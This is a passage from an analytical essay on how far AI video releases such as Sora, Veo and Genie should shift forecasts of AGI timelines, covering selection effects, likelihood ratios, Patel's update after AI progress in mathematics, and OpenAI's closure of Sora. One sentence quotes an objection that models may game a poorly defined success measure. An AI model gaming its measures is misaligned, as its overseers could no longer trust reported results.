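A launch video is weaker evidence if the developer chose it from many attempts. Suppose a reliable model gets a scene right half the time and an unreliable one gets it right a tenth of the time. A randomly chosen clip is five times as likely to be correct if it comes from the reliable model. If the developer makes 30 clips and publishes the best, the reliable model almost certainly produces a correct one, but the unreliable model does so 96 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.04.

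A forecaster who doesn't know how many clips the developer made should assume it made many. Published success counts for unselected clips avoid this selection problem, as do tests by outsiders. Selected clips still show that a model can do something at least once. That was informative in February 2024, when many people had never seen an AI produce a coherent minute of video, but it is much less informative once several companies can do it.

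### Surprise and transfer

A recorded forecast makes it easier to tell whether a result is surprising, because people tend to believe afterward that they saw it coming. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If laundry-folding robots arrive on schedule, Erdil will have little reason to change that date, while someone who had predicted them for 2035 would have much more reason to revise their own estimate.

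In the same debate, Erdil puts about 20 percent on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts more than 50 percent on it. Those probabilities correspond to odds of 0.25 and above 1, so Erdil would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 4 to reach Kokotajlo's position. If each release had a ratio of 1.125, it would take about a dozen to move him that far, and they would have to be independent, which successive video models are not.

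A release can also undermine one part of a forecast without settling the rest. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, LeCun had indicated only days before Sora's launch that researchers did not know how to produce video like Sora's. Sora was strong evidence against that view. After the launch, LeCun argued that the clips did not show any understanding of the physical world. A few clips are much weaker evidence on that separate claim, but someone who has just been wrong about what a method can produce should be less confident about its other limits.

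Transfer to tasks outside video would also justify a larger update, because it is hard to explain as better imitation of footage. One example would be a robot that learned to clear a table in Genie and then did so in real kitchens. Another would be a training method that researchers invented for video and then used to improve language models. Methods have moved between tasks before. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and later found that it worked for predicting text and generating images. Sora, which combines transformers with diffusion, is an example of a method moving into video. A skill or method that moved out of video and made AI better at research or practical work would be much stronger evidence about AGI.

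### When results are disappointing

If success would raise an estimate, failure has to lower it. The table starts from 30 percent in each row and uses illustrative probabilities.

| Possible observation | Probability if AGI comes by the date | Probability if it does not | Estimate if observed | Estimate if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better-looking video generator appears within a year | 0.9 | 0.8 | 32.5% | 18% |
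| Robots gain broad skills from generated worlds within three years | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% | 25% |
| The next two Genie releases lose hidden objects as often as Genie 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% | 36% |

In every row, the two possible estimates average 30 percent when weighted by the probability of each outcome. For the robots, the forecaster gives success a probability of 0.16 and failure 0.84, and 0.16 × 56.25 + 0.84 × 25 = 30. A forecaster who would move to 56 percent after a success but stay at 30 after a failure is making a mistake and will drift toward short timelines whatever happens.

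In the first row, the release raises the estimate by 2.5 points, while its absence lowers it by about 12, because a release was so likely under either hypothesis that not seeing one would be surprising. In practice a missing release means less than this, because a company can drop a video product for commercial reasons. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.65 instead, a missing release would lower the estimate only to 27 percent.

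*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023, shows how to record such updates in advance. It predicted that Google's first Gemini model would be about as good as GPT-4, and defined a surprise as an average difference of more than 10 percentage points across many benchmarks. A substantially better Gemini would make the author slightly more confident in short timelines, and a substantially worse one would slightly lengthen the author's timelines. If AI agents were still as poor at the end of 2024 as in 2023, those timelines would also lengthen, but only a little, because the next generation or two might still succeed. A forecaster could do the same for the next Genie by choosing a test and a threshold before the announcement.

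### How people reacted to Sora, Veo and Genie

Two commentators drew very different conclusions from the same Sora clips in February 2024. Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the cloud-computing company Lambda, saw Sora's general abilities and its improvement with more computing power as the strongest evidence yet that simple scaling will lead to AGI. He thought AGI was only ten to a hundred times more scale away. Mowshowitz called Sora technically impressive but not unexpected. Commenting on Balaban's conclusion, he wrote that the release "did not update me much".

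Neither Balaban nor Mowshowitz put numbers on the likelihoods, but they probably disagreed about how likely a model like Sora was if scaling doesn't lead to AGI. Both could have given it a probability of 0.9 if scaling does. If Balaban gave it only 0.3 otherwise, his likelihood ratio was 3. If Mowshowitz gave it 0.8, his was 1.125. They could therefore agree about the quality of the clips and still update by very different amounts.

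Mowshowitz's view looks better supported. Scaling can produce excellent video without producing AI that can do research or run a business, so Sora was quite likely to appear even if scaling falls short of AGI. OpenAI's evidence was also a set of selected samples, and larger video models improved unevenly on later physics tests. Balaban was right that a method that had worked for text was now working for video, which gave people who had doubted this would happen a good reason to update.

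The main timeline forecasters have hardly used later video releases as evidence. Redwood Research's 2025 forecast came out after Veo 3 and Genie 3, and the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast came out after Genie 4, but both relied on evidence about software and AI research. The forecasters may well have admired the video models, but they had better evidence for the questions they were asking.

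Most public reactions to Genie came from people who judged it as a product or a technical achievement. Togelius (2025), in *Genie 3 and the future of neural game engines*, had early access to the model as a games researcher and called it by far the most advanced of its kind. That judgment compares Genie 3 with earlier neural game engines and implies no date for AGI. The host of the podcast *AI Explained* asked the developers whether Genie 3 would really lead to reliable agents, which is the more relevant question for a forecast. After Genie 4, the TechRadar columnist Eric Hal Schwartz called the model extraordinary but was sceptical, "or perhaps cynical", about Google's reference to AGI. None of them gave a probability before and after the release, so their reactions don't show how far Genie moved their expectations.

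### Why mathematics changed Patel's mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reported a large change in his estimates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. According to the Limitless Podcast, he had suggested a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 in an earlier interview. These estimates concern different milestones, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them, but the change is much larger than a routine release could justify.

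A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. By Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models with such broad knowledge weren't combining ideas from different fields to make discoveries. They have since done so in mathematics, which resolved a doubt he had already put on record.

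Patel also argues that success in mathematics should carry over to AI research, because current models are best at well-defined problems where they can try many ideas and check the results, and much AI research is of this kind. For example, a researcher can test a new training method by measuring how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Patel also gives direct evidence that the carry-over to AI research has begun. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used internal coding agents most heavily increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

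The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about methods that work than about new theory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as prediction error on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. This answers only part of the objection, because a system could improve on all these measures and still do poorly at work where success is hard to define. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but could not do his video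 editor's job.

A forecaster who has already counted AI's progress in programming should also be careful about counting its progress in mathematics at full weight, because both depend heavily on the same method, training with answers that a program can check. Progress in mathematics still adds some evidence because it shows how far this method can go, and Patel's argument requires only that the method also work for AI research.

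Video models have produced nothing comparable so far. A video release would justify an update of this size only if it exceeded what people had predicted and there was a clear reason to expect the same ability to speed up AI research or, for a forecaster who includes physical work, to make robots useful.

### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that this included the phone app, the website and the service for outside developers, and that Sora had been using a significant amount of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, and OpenAI had already moved its processing capacity to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud. The research team stayed, and OpenAI told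 Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that it would continue to work on world simulation to advance robotics.

One can read Sora's closure as evidence that video generation is not central to progress toward AGI. In 2024 OpenAI presented Sora as a foundation for AGI, but two years later, when computing power ran short, it gave priority to coding. It made that choice knowing more than outsiders about what its video models can do. Most tellingly, the company rejected the Sora team's proposal to train a new model for generating videos inside ChatGPT because of the cost. If OpenAI had considered video generation essential to AGI, it would have had a strong reason to train that model even if the app was failing.

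The other reading is that a consumer product failed while the research continued. Daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half. Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on a public leaderboard of video generators when OpenAI decided to leave the market. A company could close such an app and still believe that world models will be essential for robots. The team's new direction fits this reading, as well as the distinction between video as entertainment and video as a way to predict the effects of actions.

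The closure was likely under both readings, so it should change a forecaster's view of video only slightly. OpenAI's promise to continue the research adds little, because a company closing a popular product would probably say something similar either way. The team's computing budget or results on real robots would be more informative.

Sora's closure also affects estimates of when AGI will arrive. If coding agents are the faster route to automated AI research, moving computing power from Sora to Spud brings AGI slightly closer, even though the closure weakens the case for video as a route. Someone who thinks AGI depends on world models should conclude that the move delays it.

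Google made a similar turn toward coding without giving up world models. In September, Pearl (2026), in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping...*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini 3.8 Flash would narrow Google's gap in coding. Eight weeks later, Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, which uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervise events in the simulation. Coding and world-model research compete for chips, but one can also benefit from the other.

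Commentators had disagreed similarly when OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, argued that a company expecting its technology to run large parts of the economy soon wouldn't be trying to sell advertising alongside silly videos. He took the app as a sign that OpenAI had realised its models weren't powerful enough. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argued instead that likes, views and comments would give OpenAI rich feedback for building a world simulator, just as ChatGPT had given it feedback for text.

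Later events count against both arguments. By Newport's reasoning, if launching the app was evidence for long timelines, closing it to concentrate on coding should be evidence for shorter ones, because it would suggest that OpenAI again expected its models to transform the economy. More likely, neither the launch nor the closure revealed much, since a large company can sell entertainment while it pursues something more ambitious. CivAI's argument is hard to square with OpenAI's decision to give up the feedback but keep the research. Viewers also tend to reward clips for being funny or striking, which would do little to teach a model how a cup falls.

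### Whether video slows down other research

Some people who worry about AI risk welcomed OpenAI's investment in Sora 2 because video can use almost unlimited computing power, and they would rather see it go to clips than to research that might lead to dangerous systems. By this argument, a big video release could be a sign of slightly longer timelines, because the developer used chips for video when they could have trained or run a research agent.

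The closure supports the premise that video and coding compete for the same chips, since OpenAI moved capacity from one to the other. But the effect on timelines is probably small. If a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on video, and progress toward automated research is proportional to the computing power it has left, work that would have taken two years takes about five and a half weeks longer. If progress has diminishing returns to computing power, the delay is shorter. Rivals that spend less on video would not be delayed.

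Video models could also speed up AI development. A profitable video product would pay for more chips, and a popular one would give its owner more influence over regulation, including the power to resist a pause in AI development. Sora lost money, so it did not help pay for chips, and even a company with money can add chips only slowly when every company is short of them. Robots trained with video models could eventually bring in much more revenue than video clips do.

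The argument depends most on which kind of research leads to AGI. If AGI comes from language models and automated research, computing power spent on video is mostly a diversion and delays AGI only briefly. If it comes from world models, the same spending brings AGI closer, and someone hoping for a slowdown should prefer that the chips go to language models. OpenAI closed the app but kept its world-simulation team, so the closure doesn't show whether its spending on video was a diversion or progress toward AGI.
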